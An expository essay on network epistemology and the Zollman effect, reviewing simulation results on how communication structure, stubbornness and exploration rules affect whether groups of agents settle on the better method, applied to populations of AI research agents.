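# Network epistemology and the Zollman effect: how results should flow among AI research agents

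## The question and the model behind it

Human scientists share results through journals, conferences and informal conversation, all of which are slow and patchy. Research agents are AI systems that propose, run and report research with little human help. Thousands of them, perhaps one day millions, could read every result as soon as it appears. The question is whether they should.

Work in economics and philosophy since the late 1990s gives some reason to hesitate before sharing every result with everyone, even though more evidence ought to improve judgement. In computer models of scientific communities, a group whose members all see every result immediately can drop the better of two theories after a run of bad luck. Groups with fewer links make that mistake less often but take longer to settle on a theory. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect, after Kevin Zollman of Carnegie Mellon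 University, who found it in simulations.

Large populations of agents already exist. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That figure covers engineering as well as research, and it doesn't show how much the agents read of one another's work. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of what the company measured, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

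Other groups of agents do share their findings. In an Anthropic demonstration in April 2026, nine parallel agents posted theirs to a common forum (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger case, in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks on a shared preprint server and chat workspace. The practice is not confined to a few companies. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026) counted 139 public code repositories and 101 papers about such systems as of 10 June 2026 in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*.

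Running a million agents on one problem is still an extrapolation, and it may be a poor investment. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from existing experiments that the gain on hard problems shrinks very quickly as one adds parallel agents. His argument concerns how many agents to run. The separate question of how to connect them arises with nine agents on a forum as much as with 30,000 on a platform.

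### Groups and single reasoners

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and reasonable belief. Much of it concerns what one person should believe given her evidence, some of which comes from other people. Network epistemology starts with the group. In the handbook chapter *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman defines it as the study of how the structure of a social network influences the way people acquire, transmit and abandon beliefs. It studies epistemic networks, each made up of a set of inquirers and the links through which they see one another's results.

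Zollman points out in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that even a full theory of how each scientist ought to reason would not settle which pattern of communication best serves a community of scientists who reason that way.

The handbook chapter illustrates the gap with a puzzle from economics. A bag holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person in turn privately draws three and then announces which colour they think is in the majority. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people ahead of you have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, so her draw and yours together give blue a tie at best. The other two announcements are slight further evidence for red, so you say red. People behind you reason the same way, and the whole line can end up wrong even though the marbles they drew, taken together, pointed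 to the right answer. This can happen without anyone reasoning badly, because each person hears the others' conclusions but doesn't see their draws.

Research agents with a common archive could avoid that failure, since they can post their actual draws. But in the marble game, everyone gets a draw whatever they believe. Research rarely works that way, because a scientist who thinks a method is worthless does not run the experiment that might change her mind.

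### The bandit model

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of this second situation in 1998. It is a form of two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options with uncertain payoffs, where one learns about an option only when someone tries it. Zollman applied the model to science, using medical treatments as the example. The options could equally be two ways of training an AI system.

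Everyone knows how often an old method succeeds, say half the time. A new method is either slightly better, at 51 percent, or slightly worse, at 49 percent. Everyone knows these are the only two possibilities, but nobody knows which is true. (The percentages are illustrative. The model requires that the new method do better on average than the old one in one case and worse in the other.) Each agent begins with a prior, the probability it gives to "the new method is better" before seeing any evidence. In Zollman's version the priors are random numbers between 0 and 1, so a group starts out with both enthusiasts and sceptics.

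The model then runs in rounds. At the start of each round, every agent greedily chooses the option that currently looks best, without running trials just to learn. An agent that assigns probability *p* to the new method being better expects that method to succeed at a rate of 0.51*p* + 0.49(1 − *p*). This rate exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p* exceeds 0.5, so agents with *p* above 0.5 use the new method and agents with *p* below 0.5 use the old one. Each agent applies its method to a batch of cases, such as ten patients or ten training runs, and counts the successes. It then revises *p* using its own count and the counts of its neighbours, the agents it is linked to. In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other, so each sees all the counts.

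Scientists have an incentive to choose greedily, even if doing so seems short-sighted. A doctor who thinks the old treatment is better, for example, has good reason to give it to the patient in front of her. In his handbook chapter, Zollman describes exploration as a public good. Whoever tries a probably inferior option bears the loss if it turns out worse, while the whole group gets the knowledge, so individuals left to themselves may explore too little.

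For the revision, agents use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Write H for "the new method is better" and E for the result an agent has seen. Then

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)].

The arithmetic is easier with odds, that is *p* divided by 1 − *p*. In that form the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not H).

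With the rates above, each success with the new method multiplies the odds by 51/49 and each failure multiplies them by 49/51, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. An agent whose *p* is 0.51 has odds of 51/49. Suppose it tries the new method ten times and gets four successes and six failures, a surplus of minus two. Its odds become 51/49 × (49/51)² = 49/51, and its *p* falls to 0.49, so it switches to the old method.

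Such batches are common. If the new method is better, ten trials will produce more failures than successes about 35 percent of the time, and even a thousand trials will do so about a quarter of the time. The example is deliberately hard, because agents would almost immediately recognize a new method with a 90 percent success rate as better.

These agents are Bayesian in a limited sense. They update on a neighbour's counts but infer nothing from her choice of experiment, although that choice is a clue to what she has learned from others.

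### How a group loses the better method

One agent's response to a poor batch matters less than the combined effect of several agents responding the same way. Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, A to D. C and D favour the new treatment, so they test it, while A and B stay with the old one. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Everyone agrees that a result like C's or D's has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each bad result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

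| Researcher | Prior | First choice | If C and D keep their results to themselves | If everyone sees both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | old | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.56 | 0.46 |

When everyone sees both results, all four end up below one half and nobody tests the new treatment again. The chance of this in the first round, given that the new treatment is better, is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Had D seen only her own result she would have stayed at 0.56 and gone on testing. (Zollman's footnote has 0.5621 for this figure where the rule gives 0.5641, a slip that changes nothing.)

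Suppose that C and D keep quiet and that each test comes out either for or against the new treatment. C gives up after the first round, but D tests again, and with probability 0.6 her second result is favourable and takes her back to 0.66. The new treatment has no users left after two rounds only if C's first test and both of D's go against it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The group that shares everything has a 0.16 chance of abandoning the treatment in the first round alone. But if C and D keep quiet and D turns out to be right, A, B and C never hear of it and carry on with the worse treatment.

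The sharing group has fallen into lock-in, where everyone has dropped the better option and no new evidence about it can arrive. Treating more patients with the old treatment does not help, because it succeeds at the same rate whether the new one is better or worse. Each result is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is 1 and the researchers' opinions of the new treatment do not change.

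The group cannot recover because the researchers get evidence only by acting, and work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one. It could recover if results on the new treatment kept arriving from outside, or if experience with the old one also provided evidence about the new one.

The group can get trapped only when a good new idea has poor early results. If the new treatment is the worse of the two and the group wrongly favours it, its members keep using it until the accumulated failures show them their mistake. Zollman notes that in this case the group is certain to reach the truth eventually, and the network affects only how soon.

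Transient diversity protects a group. Its members pursue different approaches long enough to test them fairly, then settle on the best one. The diversity has to be transient because a community that never agreed would leave some members permanently using the worse method. Members start with different priors, which provides some diversity. Full sharing reduces it because everyone then updates on the same evidence, so a run of bad results pushes them all in the same direction at once.

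Bala and Goyal proved a similar result for infinite populations. If infinitely many agents stand in a line and each sees only the neighbours on either side, then under mild assumptions about their priors the population is certain to reach the truth, because the chance that every agent gets misleading results vanishes as the line grows. If everyone can also see the results of a small "royal family", reaching the truth is no longer certain, because a run of misleading results in that family can affect the whole population. But real communities are finite, and adding the royal family changes both the number of links and how unequally they are distributed. Zollman simulated small groups to separate these effects, and again the less connected groups were slower but more often right.

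### Models, experiments and running systems

A model like this can show that a group of sensible agents could lose a good theory through communication alone, and it shows each step by which that happens. Modellers can also make comparisons that nobody could make with real people, such as changing who talks to whom in a community of ten thousand, or giving its members confirmation bias (a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) and then removing it. The model cannot show how often real communities are in the situation it describes. That depends on whether their members choose greedily, how close the rival methods are, and whether evidence about a neglected method stops coming in.

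Experiments put people, or more recently language-model agents, into networks of different shapes and compare how the groups do. The handbook chapter distinguishes two things these experiments can test: whether individuals follow the rule the model gives them, and whether the group as a whole behaves as the model predicts. In laboratory versions of the marble game, groups wasted information much as the theory predicts, but individuals departed from the Bayesian rule in several ways. Sometimes this helped the group, as when someone ignored the crowd and acted on her own draw. Group behavior that matches the model's prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model has the mechanism right. Human experiments are also small, because varying the links among five or ten people is feasible but doing so among thousands is very hard. Copies of a software agent are much easier to obtain, which is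 one reason to run these experiments on language models.

Systems already in operation, such as the platform with 30,000 agents, have the scale and the real research problems that laboratory groups lack, but they have no controls. If the agents converge early on one approach, there is no second population with the same models, budget and problems but a sparser network to compare them with. The agents might have converged because of the links between them, because they are similar to one another, or because the approach was the best available.

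## Zollman's simulations: fewer links, slower but more often right

### The line and the royal family

A farmer deciding whether to plant a new seed can learn from her own harvests and from those of a few neighbours. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, asked when a population that learns this way ends up with the best option.

Their first theorem is that in any connected network, meaning one in which a chain of links joins every pair of agents, all the agents do equally well in the long run. Suppose one agent keeps using the better method forever. Her neighbour sees her results accumulate until they convince him, and he switches. His own neighbours then see his results and switch too, and so on along the chain until everyone uses the better method. A connected group therefore fails to settle on the better method only if every agent gives up on it.

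In a finite group, it is always possible for everyone to drop the method. Even the keenest agent would drop it after enough failures in a row, and there is some chance, however small, that everyone starts with that many failures. On an infinite line of agents, the chance is zero. Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* (1996, working-paper version) gives the proof in detail, which also shows what protects the line.

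To illustrate the argument, suppose a new method succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is better than the old one and 40 percent if it is worse, while the old one succeeds half the time. The new method is in fact better. Everyone starts out slightly in favour of it, and each agent makes one trial per round.

1. A user of the new method has a one-in-three chance that her successes never fall behind her failures, however long she goes on. (This is a standard result about random walks: the chance is 1 − 0.4/0.6.)
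2. An agent on the line sees three sets of results, her own and those of the neighbour on each side. With probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27, none of the three ever falls behind. In that case her confidence never drops below its starting point and she uses the new method forever.
3. Every third agent along the line sees an entirely different set of results. Bala and Goyal call such agents locally independent. Their luck is independent too, so the chance that *n* of them all give up is at most (26/27)ⁿ.
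4. By the first theorem, one agent who persists is enough. The whole group's chance of failure is therefore also at most (26/27)ⁿ.

For a ring of 300 agents, *n* is 100 and the bound is about 2 percent. For a ring of 3,000 it is negligible, and it approaches zero as the ring grows. When Bala and Goyal simulated rings of different sizes, the chance of failure fell roughly exponentially with size.

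Now add a royal family of five agents whom everyone can see. Suppose all the priors lie between 0.5 and 0.69, so that everyone tries the new method in the first round, and suppose all five royals fail. The chance of that is 0.4 to the fifth power, about one in a hundred. Every agent on the line then sees at least five failures and at most three successes, one of her own and one from each neighbour. The surplus of at least two failures multiplies her odds by 4/9 or less. A prior of 0.69 corresponds to odds of just under 9/4, so even the most confident agents end up below even odds. Everyone switches to the old method in the second round, so no further evidence about the new one ever appears.

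Meanwhile the agents on the line have carried out infinitely many trials of the new method, and 60 percent of them succeeded. Together these trials would settle the question, but each agent sees only a few of them, and the same five failures outweigh the rest of what it sees. The extra links do harm because they give everyone the same small sample. If every agent could see every trial, the first round would have shown that the new method was better. (Bala and Goyal exclude this case by assuming that each agent sees only finitely many others.) The royal family is therefore a poor model of research agents that read everything, but a better one of agents that each read a few results closely and otherwise rely on one leaderboard or daily digest.

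Either of two changes makes an infinite population safe again, even with a royal family. The first is a wide enough spread of priors. If, for any level of confidence short of certainty, someone on the line is more confident than that, then someone will keep trying the new method despite the royals' unlucky results. The second is the possibility of extremely strong evidence. If a single trial can sometimes favour the new method by an arbitrarily large factor, then someone on the line will eventually get a result that outweighs everything the royals have reported. This can't happen in the 60/40 example, because one success multiplies the odds by at most 1.5.

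The agents in these models choose greedily and draw no inference from what their neighbours choose. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) studied strategic agents, who take account of their own future payoffs and of one another's behaviour. They found that a royal family can block learning among these agents too, if there is a limit to how strong an agent's private evidence can be.

### Ten thousand runs on each network

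Zollman compared three finite networks to find out whether the extra links or their unequal distribution caused the harm. In the cycle, each agent has two neighbours in a ring. The wheel is a cycle in which one agent is also linked to all the others, making that agent a royal family of one. In the complete network, every agent is linked to every other.

Zollman set up the simulation so that the new method was better. A run ended in failure if the group fell into lock-in, or in success if every agent gave a probability above 0.9999 that the new method was better. (A long enough streak of bad luck could still have reversed a success, but Zollman judged this too unlikely to matter.) He ran the simulation 10,000 times for each network at each of several sizes, up to about ten agents, and every run ended in one of these two ways.

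At every size, the cycle succeeded most often, the wheel came second and the complete network came last. Unequal numbers of links do not explain this order. All agents have the same number of links in both the cycle and the complete network, yet the complete network did worse than the wheel, the only unequal network of the three.

Three networks are a small sample, so Zollman also simulated every connected network of three to six agents, again with 10,000 runs each. There are 112 such networks of six agents, counting networks of the same shape once. He then ran a regression on the six-agent networks to see which features predicted success. The best predictor was density, the share of all possible links that exist, and denser networks succeeded less often. Success did not correlate with how unequally the links were distributed.

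The only other feature that significantly improved the prediction was clustering, the extent to which an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. More clustered networks were less successful. This fits Bala and Goyal's proof, in which having many agents who see entirely separate results protects the group from settling on the wrong option. Neighbours in a tightly clustered group see much the same results, so they are likely to abandon the better option together.

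In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have cut the group in two. Of the five fastest, two were complete and the others were one to three links short of complete.

### Bad luck stays local, and so does good luck

The four researchers A to D show how a sparse network helps. When all four saw both of the unfavourable results, all four gave up on the better treatment. If the same four are instead connected in a ring, in the order A, C, B, D and back to A, the two who test the new treatment, C and D, sit on opposite sides and don't see each other's results. A and B see both. As before, each bad result multiplies the odds by two thirds, and each good one by one and a half.

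| Researcher | Sees | Belief after two bad results in round one | Belief if D then gets three good results in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C and D | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| B | C and D | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| C | A and B | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| D | A and B | 0.56 | 0.81 |

D carries on testing because she has seen only her own bad results. If her results improve, the ring can recover where the complete network could not, but it recovers slowly. D needs three good results in a row before B joins her, and a fourth before A does. C has no link to D, so she has to wait until B starts testing, and then one good result from B brings her back to 0.51. If C had seen D's three good results directly, the first would have been enough.

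Zollman looked for the same pattern in his simulations and found that sparse networks have more of what he calls inertia. He compared only 100 runs of the complete six-agent network with 100 runs of the most reliable one, so the ratios below are rough.

After a round in which the new method did worse than expected, about four times as many agents switched methods at once in the complete network as in the sparse one.

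The second concerned groups with only one remaining user of the new method. That person was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in the complete network as in the sparse one. In both networks, only one new result arrives in that round and the last user sees it, so the difference has to come from what she already believes. In the complete network, she has also seen the bad results that led everyone else to give up the method, and her confidence is only a little above one half when the next result comes in. In the sparse network, she has seen fewer of those results and is more confident.

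### The price in time

Fewer links slow the spread of good results as well as bad ones. Among the runs that reached the truth, the complete network needed far fewer rounds on average than the cycle, with the wheel in between. The gap widened as the networks grew. Complete networks got faster, presumably because each extra member adds to what everyone learns in a round, while cycles and wheels got slower.

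The six-agent networks are all between 80 and 90 percent reliable, so the best of them beats the worst by at most ten percentage points. Their average time to success varies far more, between 200 and 1,400 rounds. Zollman notes that a small gain in reliability can require a lot more time, and that a community might sensibly give up some accuracy to avoid the delay.

Trading speed for reliability is a worse exchange than those figures suggest, because the new method really was better in every simulation. When a new method is worse, a sparse network only delays finding that out. If only one new method in five is an improvement, a network that is ten percentage points more reliable in those cases is only two points more reliable across all new methods, and the delay applies to all of them.

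The better network therefore depends on what the group needs. Zollman recommends limiting information, while keeping the group connected, when getting the right answer matters more than anything else. He recommends more links when speed matters or when the group's first guesses are probably already close to the truth. A group of research agents looking for a slightly better optimizer might lose little by settling too early if someone will revisit the question next month. A group deciding whether a safety method works has more reason to wait if later systems will depend on it.

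The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had already argued that rewards can keep scientists from all working on the same theory. If the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, some scientists will work on an unpopular theory in the hope of a large reward. Zollman objects that this relies on people pursuing theories they believe to be wrong. In a sparse network, each scientist works on the theory she thinks is best, and the group stays divided for a while because its members have seen different evidence.

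That objection has less force for research agents, because whoever runs the group can assign some of them to an unpopular method without offering a prize. Sparse links are most useful where no one has the authority to make such assignments, or where no one knows which neglected methods deserve the effort.

### Stubborn scientists

Zollman acknowledged that his first model makes two strong assumptions. The agents know the old method's success rate exactly, and they consider only two possible rates for the new one. He dropped both assumptions in a second paper, Zollman (2009), which is usually cited by its print date of 2010. He introduced that paper with the history of research on peptic ulcers.

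Agents in this second model are uncertain about both methods, and any success rate between 0 and 1 is possible. An agent's opinion about a method takes the form of a beta distribution, a curve over all the possible rates whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. One can think of these as successes and failures that the agent has already counted before the research starts. Her estimate of the success rate is

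α ÷ (α + β),

and after *s* successes in *n* trials it becomes

(α + *s*) ÷ (α + β + *n*).

The larger an agent's α and β, the more stubborn she is. An agent with α and β both equal to 4 expects a success rate of one half. If she then sees 8 successes in 12 trials, her estimate rises to 12/20, or 0.6. An agent with α and β both equal to 50 also starts at one half, but the same 12 trials raise her estimate only to 58/112, or about 0.52.

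Groups can still get stuck on the worse method, though in a slightly different way. Zollman gives the case of someone who thinks that one method succeeds 25 percent of the time and another 75 percent. She is right about the second, but the first succeeds 80 percent of the time. She uses the second method, and it performs as she expected, so she never has a reason to try the first. Agents in this model can return to a method they dropped, however, if the one they are using gives disappointing results for long enough.

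Zollman set the two success rates at 0.5 and 0.499 and had each agent make 1,000 trials per round. The difference is very hard to detect because the success rate in 1,000 trials typically strays from its true value by about 0.016, sixteen times the difference itself. After 10,000 rounds, he checked whether every agent was using the better method.

Zollman began with agents whose initial opinions were weak enough for a single batch of results to outweigh, drawing α and β at random between 0 and 4. The cycle again did best, then the wheel, then the complete network. Across all networks of up to six agents, the denser ones again did worse on average. The effect therefore does not depend on one method already being fully understood.

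Zollman then tested whether stubbornness could help a group in the same way as sparse links. Karl Popper had suggested that science needs a limited amount of dogmatism, since a theory that nobody defends never gets a proper test. Zollman made the agents in groups of seven more stubborn by raising the upper limit on α and β step by step. With a limit of 1,000, the results were much the same as before. At around 3,000, the three networks performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the cycle had with open-minded agents. With much more stubborn agents, the order reversed and the complete network was by far the best.

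The reversal has two causes. The complete network improved because its members no longer dropped a good method after a few bad batches, even when news of those batches spread quickly. The sparse networks got worse because their members now saw too little evidence to overcome their initial opinions before the simulation stopped, and many of these groups were still divided at that point.

Zollman's illustration of very stubborn agents uses a limit of 7,000. The most pessimistic agent possible under that limit starts with an α near 0 and a β of 7,000 for the better method, as if she had already watched it fail 7,000 times. By a rough calculation, about 3.5 million trials have to reach her before her estimate of its success rate rises above 0.499. That takes about 3,500 rounds if only one of her neighbours is using the method, but fewer than 600 if six colleagues are using it and she sees all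 their results.

Sparse links and stubbornness each preserve diversity, but together they can preserve it for too long, which is why Zollman stresses that diversity should be transient. He writes in his abstract that when both features are present, diversity lasts indefinitely and the agents fail to reach the truth. The simulations support a weaker claim, since they ended after 10,000 rounds, and enough evidence from both methods would eventually outweigh any of these priors. Zollman counts a group that is still divided at that point as a failure because 10,000 rounds of experiments is already an extreme length of time, which seems fair for practical purposes.

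The first paper suggests that a community with a difficult choice should consider cutting links. The second adds that this depends on how easily its members change their minds. Sharing less protects open-minded members from being misled by unlucky early results, but stubborn ones need all the evidence they can get. The designer of a group of research agents would therefore have to measure how far a given result shifts the agents' beliefs before deciding how many results to show them.

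### How much weight the numbers can bear

In the first paper, Zollman warns against taking the absolute probabilities too seriously, because they change with the payoffs of the two methods. A ten-point difference among his six-agent networks is therefore not an estimate of how much a real laboratory would gain by sharing less. He trusts the ordering of the cycle, wheel and complete network more, and reports that it held when he varied the number of methods and the difference in their payoffs. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later tested that robustness much more widely in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017).

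The simulations show that, under some conditions, a community of sensible agents gets the right answer more often when its members see less of one another's work. One such case is enough to refute the principle that more data always makes a scientific community more reliable. Zollman presents his result roughly as a demonstration that the trade-off between speed and reliability exists.

Choosing a network for an actual group also requires knowing how hard its problem is. In his later handbook chapter, Zollman counts a choice between two methods as hard when their payoffs are close together or vary greatly from trial to trial. When one method is plainly better, individuals tend to find it on their own and maintaining a variety of approaches brings little benefit, so cutting links would slow the group down and gain it almost nothing.

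## What happens when the model's assumptions change

Zollman studied small groups, with at most slightly more than ten agents, choosing between two methods that were very hard to tell apart. The better method succeeded only about one more time per thousand tries than the worse one, and every agent always used the method that looked best to it. Other researchers have since changed these assumptions. Sparse networks keep their advantage under some of the changes, lose it under many others, and do worse than the complete network under a few.

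### How hard the choice is

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor re-ran Zollman's first model over a much wider range of settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They held the old method's success rate at 0.5 and raised the new method's from Zollman's 0.501 to as much as 0.7. They also varied each agent's trials per round from 1 to 6,000 and the group size from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 runs per setting. They compared only the cycle and the complete network, since any benefit of fewer links ought to show up between those two.

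In groups of ten agents, each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's lead was already below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time. At 52.5 percent and above, there was no difference.

The priors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so in the first round about five of the ten agents test the new method, running 5,000 trials between them. If the method's true success rate is 0.501, those trials will contain more failures than successes about 44 percent of the time. At 0.51 this happens about 8 percent of the time, and at 0.525 roughly once in 5,000. A single agent's 1,000 trials still mislead her about one time in twenty at 0.525, but in a complete network her colleagues' results correct her at once, so sharing protects the group better than isolation does.

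Smaller batches of trials make the effect larger. An agent needs about the same total amount of data to make up her mind whatever the batch size, so with small batches she reconsiders more often, each time on less new evidence. Suppose she sits in a ring and needs 1,200 results. With 20 trials per agent per round, she sees 60 results a round and has 20 occasions to change her mind. With 100 trials per agent, she has only 4. A footnote in the article gives 12 instead of 4, but the article's own figures give 4. Research agents that post every run as soon as it finishes are at the small-batch end of this range. Their operator could make the batches larger, without cutting any links, by having the agents report and reconsider less often.

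With Zollman's own success rates and 1,000 trials per round, the effect was strongest in small groups and faded as they grew. In groups of 100, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average, about 100 times as long for a gain of less than one percentage point.

Zollman wrote that the cycle, wheel and complete network kept the same order at every setting he tried. He may be right about the ranking, since Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order of their two networks reverse. But the ranking can hold even when the difference in success rates becomes too small to matter or to measure. When both networks succeed almost every time, even 10,000 runs of each will not reliably reveal a difference much below a tenth of a percentage point, and a benefit that small would not justify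 a long delay.

Across all the settings Rosenstock and colleagues tried, the groups that took longest to settle also had the largest gaps in reliability between the two networks. Sharing less therefore helps only when good data are already scarce, which they think is an odd time to recommend it. They prefer remedies that let each scientist use everything her colleagues have found, such as requiring stronger evidence before anyone drops a theory, or having agents keep investigating both options. In the February 2016 preprint of *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* they add that a larger group or larger batches can bring the same gain in reliability with fewer extra rounds.

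They also report that the effect is absent from most of the range they explored. That finding depends on the range they chose, and would be different if they had stopped at 0.51 instead of 0.7. It doesn't measure how often real research problems are hard. Some surely are. For example, when an agent compares two training recipes for a model, the improvement can easily be smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe.

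### Trying the option that looks worse

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, kept the problem hard and changed how agents choose. In their model, as Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, eight agents in a cycle or a complete network choose between two options. One always yields 0, and the other yields a random amount that averages 1, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 9. Each agent identifies the option with the higher average yield in all the results it has seen. In the next round it takes that option with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, so setting ε to zero gives greedy choice again.

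Agents in the cycle earned more on average than agents in the complete network when ε was small, but less when ε was larger. Average payoff over all agents and all rounds is a different measure from the share of runs that end on the better option, but a group does well on either measure by using the better option.

If all eight agents prefer the wrong option and ε is 0.35, at least one of them still tries the better one in 97 percent of rounds. In the complete network, everyone sees the result. An agent in the cycle sees only its own choices and those of two neighbours, and at least one of those three tries the better option in 73 percent of rounds. So the mistake doesn't last long in either network, though agents in the complete network have more evidence to correct it. If ε is 0.05, the figures drop to 34 and 14 percent. Correction is slow in both networks, so avoiding the shared mistake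 in the first place matters more.

When Rosenstock and colleagues re-ran this model, they raised the better option's average payoff in steps from 1 to 4 and tried standard deviations of 3 and 9. They used an ε of 0.05, where the cycle had done better, and one of 0.35, where the complete network had. Both advantages shrank as the better option became easier to recognize. With the original payoffs, an agent's 50 trials of the better option in one round average less than zero about a fifth of the time. With an average payoff of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, that practically never happens. The researchers ran each setting only 100 times, far fewer than in the main study, but these results also suggest that the network matters when the problem is hard, and that which network is better depends on how much the agents explore.

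Exploring at a fixed rate is wasteful. At an ε of 0.35, a group that learned long ago which option is better still tries the worse one in about a third of its rounds. Better rules explore a lot when there is little evidence and less as evidence accumulates. Two such rules are standard for bandit problems, and both prevent a group from permanently abandoning an option, even when every agent sees every result.

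The upper confidence bound rule gives each method a score and picks the highest. One common version is

score = observed success rate + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of times anyone has tried that method, *t* is the total number of trials of all methods, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for being little known. Suppose a group has tried a new method 100 times and seen 42 successes, although its true rate is 51 percent. Luck that bad comes up about one time in twenty. A greedy group would leave the new method for one that works half the time and might never come back. Under the scoring rule, the new method's bonus grows as trials of the old one accumulate, while the old method's own bonus shrinks. After about 173 trials of the old method, the new one scores 0.42 + 0.335 and the old one 0.50 + 0.255. The two are level, and the group goes back for another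 look. It will always go back eventually, because ln *t* grows without limit while *n* stands still.

Under Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, an agent uses each method with a probability equal to its current belief that the method is the best. In the earlier example of four medical researchers, A to D shared two unlucky results and ended with beliefs in the new treatment of 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. If they choose greedily, none of them ever tests it again. If they switch to Thompson sampling at that point, the chance that nobody tests it in the next round is 0.82 × 0.70 × 0.68 × 0.54, or about 0.21. Their beliefs don't change until someone tests it, so the chance that nobody does for five rounds in a row is about one in 2,400.

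More bad results could lower those beliefs further, but a very large drop is unlikely. Suppose the new method succeeds 51 percent of the time and the alternative hypothesis is 49 percent. Each trial multiplies the odds against the new method, (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, by 49/51 with probability 0.51 and by 51/49 with probability 0.49. The average multiplier is 0.49 + 0.51 = 1, so on average these odds do not rise, however many trials the agents run. By Ville's inequality, a standard theorem, the chance of such a quantity ever reaching *k* times its starting value is at most 1/*k*. An agent that starts out undecided therefore has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever falling to a belief of 1 percent. Its belief never reaches zero and testing continues, whereas a greedy agent would have stopped testing at 50 percent. In the long run, the tests show that the new method is better.

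So lock-in comes from full sharing combined with greedy choice and a problem in which work on one method reveals nothing about the other, rather than from full sharing alone. Rosenstock and colleagues reach much the same diagnosis in the preprint. For a community that can't collect more data, their preferred remedy is to stop agents from always taking the option they currently believe is better.

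The exploration rules prevent agents from permanently abandoning a method, but a group with a deadline may still be using the wrong one when time runs out. The rules also don't make it easier to tell nearly equal methods apart. It takes about a million trials for the gap between success rates of 0.501 and 0.5 to reach twice the typical error of the estimate. When many agents work in parallel from the same data, the scoring rule has them all pick the same method in the same round because they all compute the same scores, whereas Thompson sampling spreads them across methods.

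Individual scientists have little incentive to explore, but the operator of a group of research agents both pays for the exploratory runs and gets the benefit. The operator can impose a rule that requires agents to explore. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models follow such a rule and whether they choose greedily without one.

*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares network density with community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties. It concludes that cutting links is only one of several ways to make a group more accurate, and finds that gains in accuracy often use a lot of resources. Someone choosing among these options should therefore compare the resources each one needs for the same gain.

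### Cautious agents, critics and arguments

In Zollman's model, a scientist abandons her theory as soon as its rival looks better, and nobody tells her what is wrong with the theory she holds. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, replaced these and other assumptions with ones they considered more realistic.

Frey and Šešelja first changed the success rates. Zollman fixed these for the whole of a run, but theories change as people work on them. In the new model, the true theory's success rate rises slowly towards 1 and the false theory's falls slowly towards 0. The agents then eventually choose the better theory, so Frey and Šešelja measured how many rounds passed before every agent had settled on it for good. They did 10,000 runs for each setting, with up to 100,000 rounds in a run. To make the inquiry hard, they let the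 rates change only rarely. With this change alone, they could still reproduce Zollman's results.

They then added three features, separately and in combination:

- Inertia: an agent changes theory only after the rival has looked better for a number of rounds, such as ten.
- Criticism: when a colleague's results for the rival theory are better than an agent expected, this counts as a challenge to the agent's own theory. Its success rate then moves an extra 0.1 percent, upwards if the theory is true and downwards if it is false.
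- A threshold: an agent regards the rival as better only if it is ahead by at least 0.1, because scientists often can't tell which of two similar theories deserves more work.

Rosenstock and colleagues had found that sparse networks help only on hard problems. Frey and Šešelja found typical hard problems where this benefit does not appear. On hard problems, groups did well if their members either criticised one another or were slow to switch theories, and the number of links did not always matter much.

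The result on criticism depends heavily on how criticism is modelled. In these simulations it always moves a theory in the right direction, whereas in real science a mistaken objection can lead people to abandon a good idea. The result on inertia assumes less, and it suggests a simple safeguard for research agents, who could see every result at once but wait before dropping a method. The change of measure also matters. If every group is sure to find the truth eventually, all networks are equally reliable in the long run and differ only in speed. The study therefore shows that the case for sparse networks depends on how scientists behave, but it does not repeat Zollman's test of reliability under the new assumptions.

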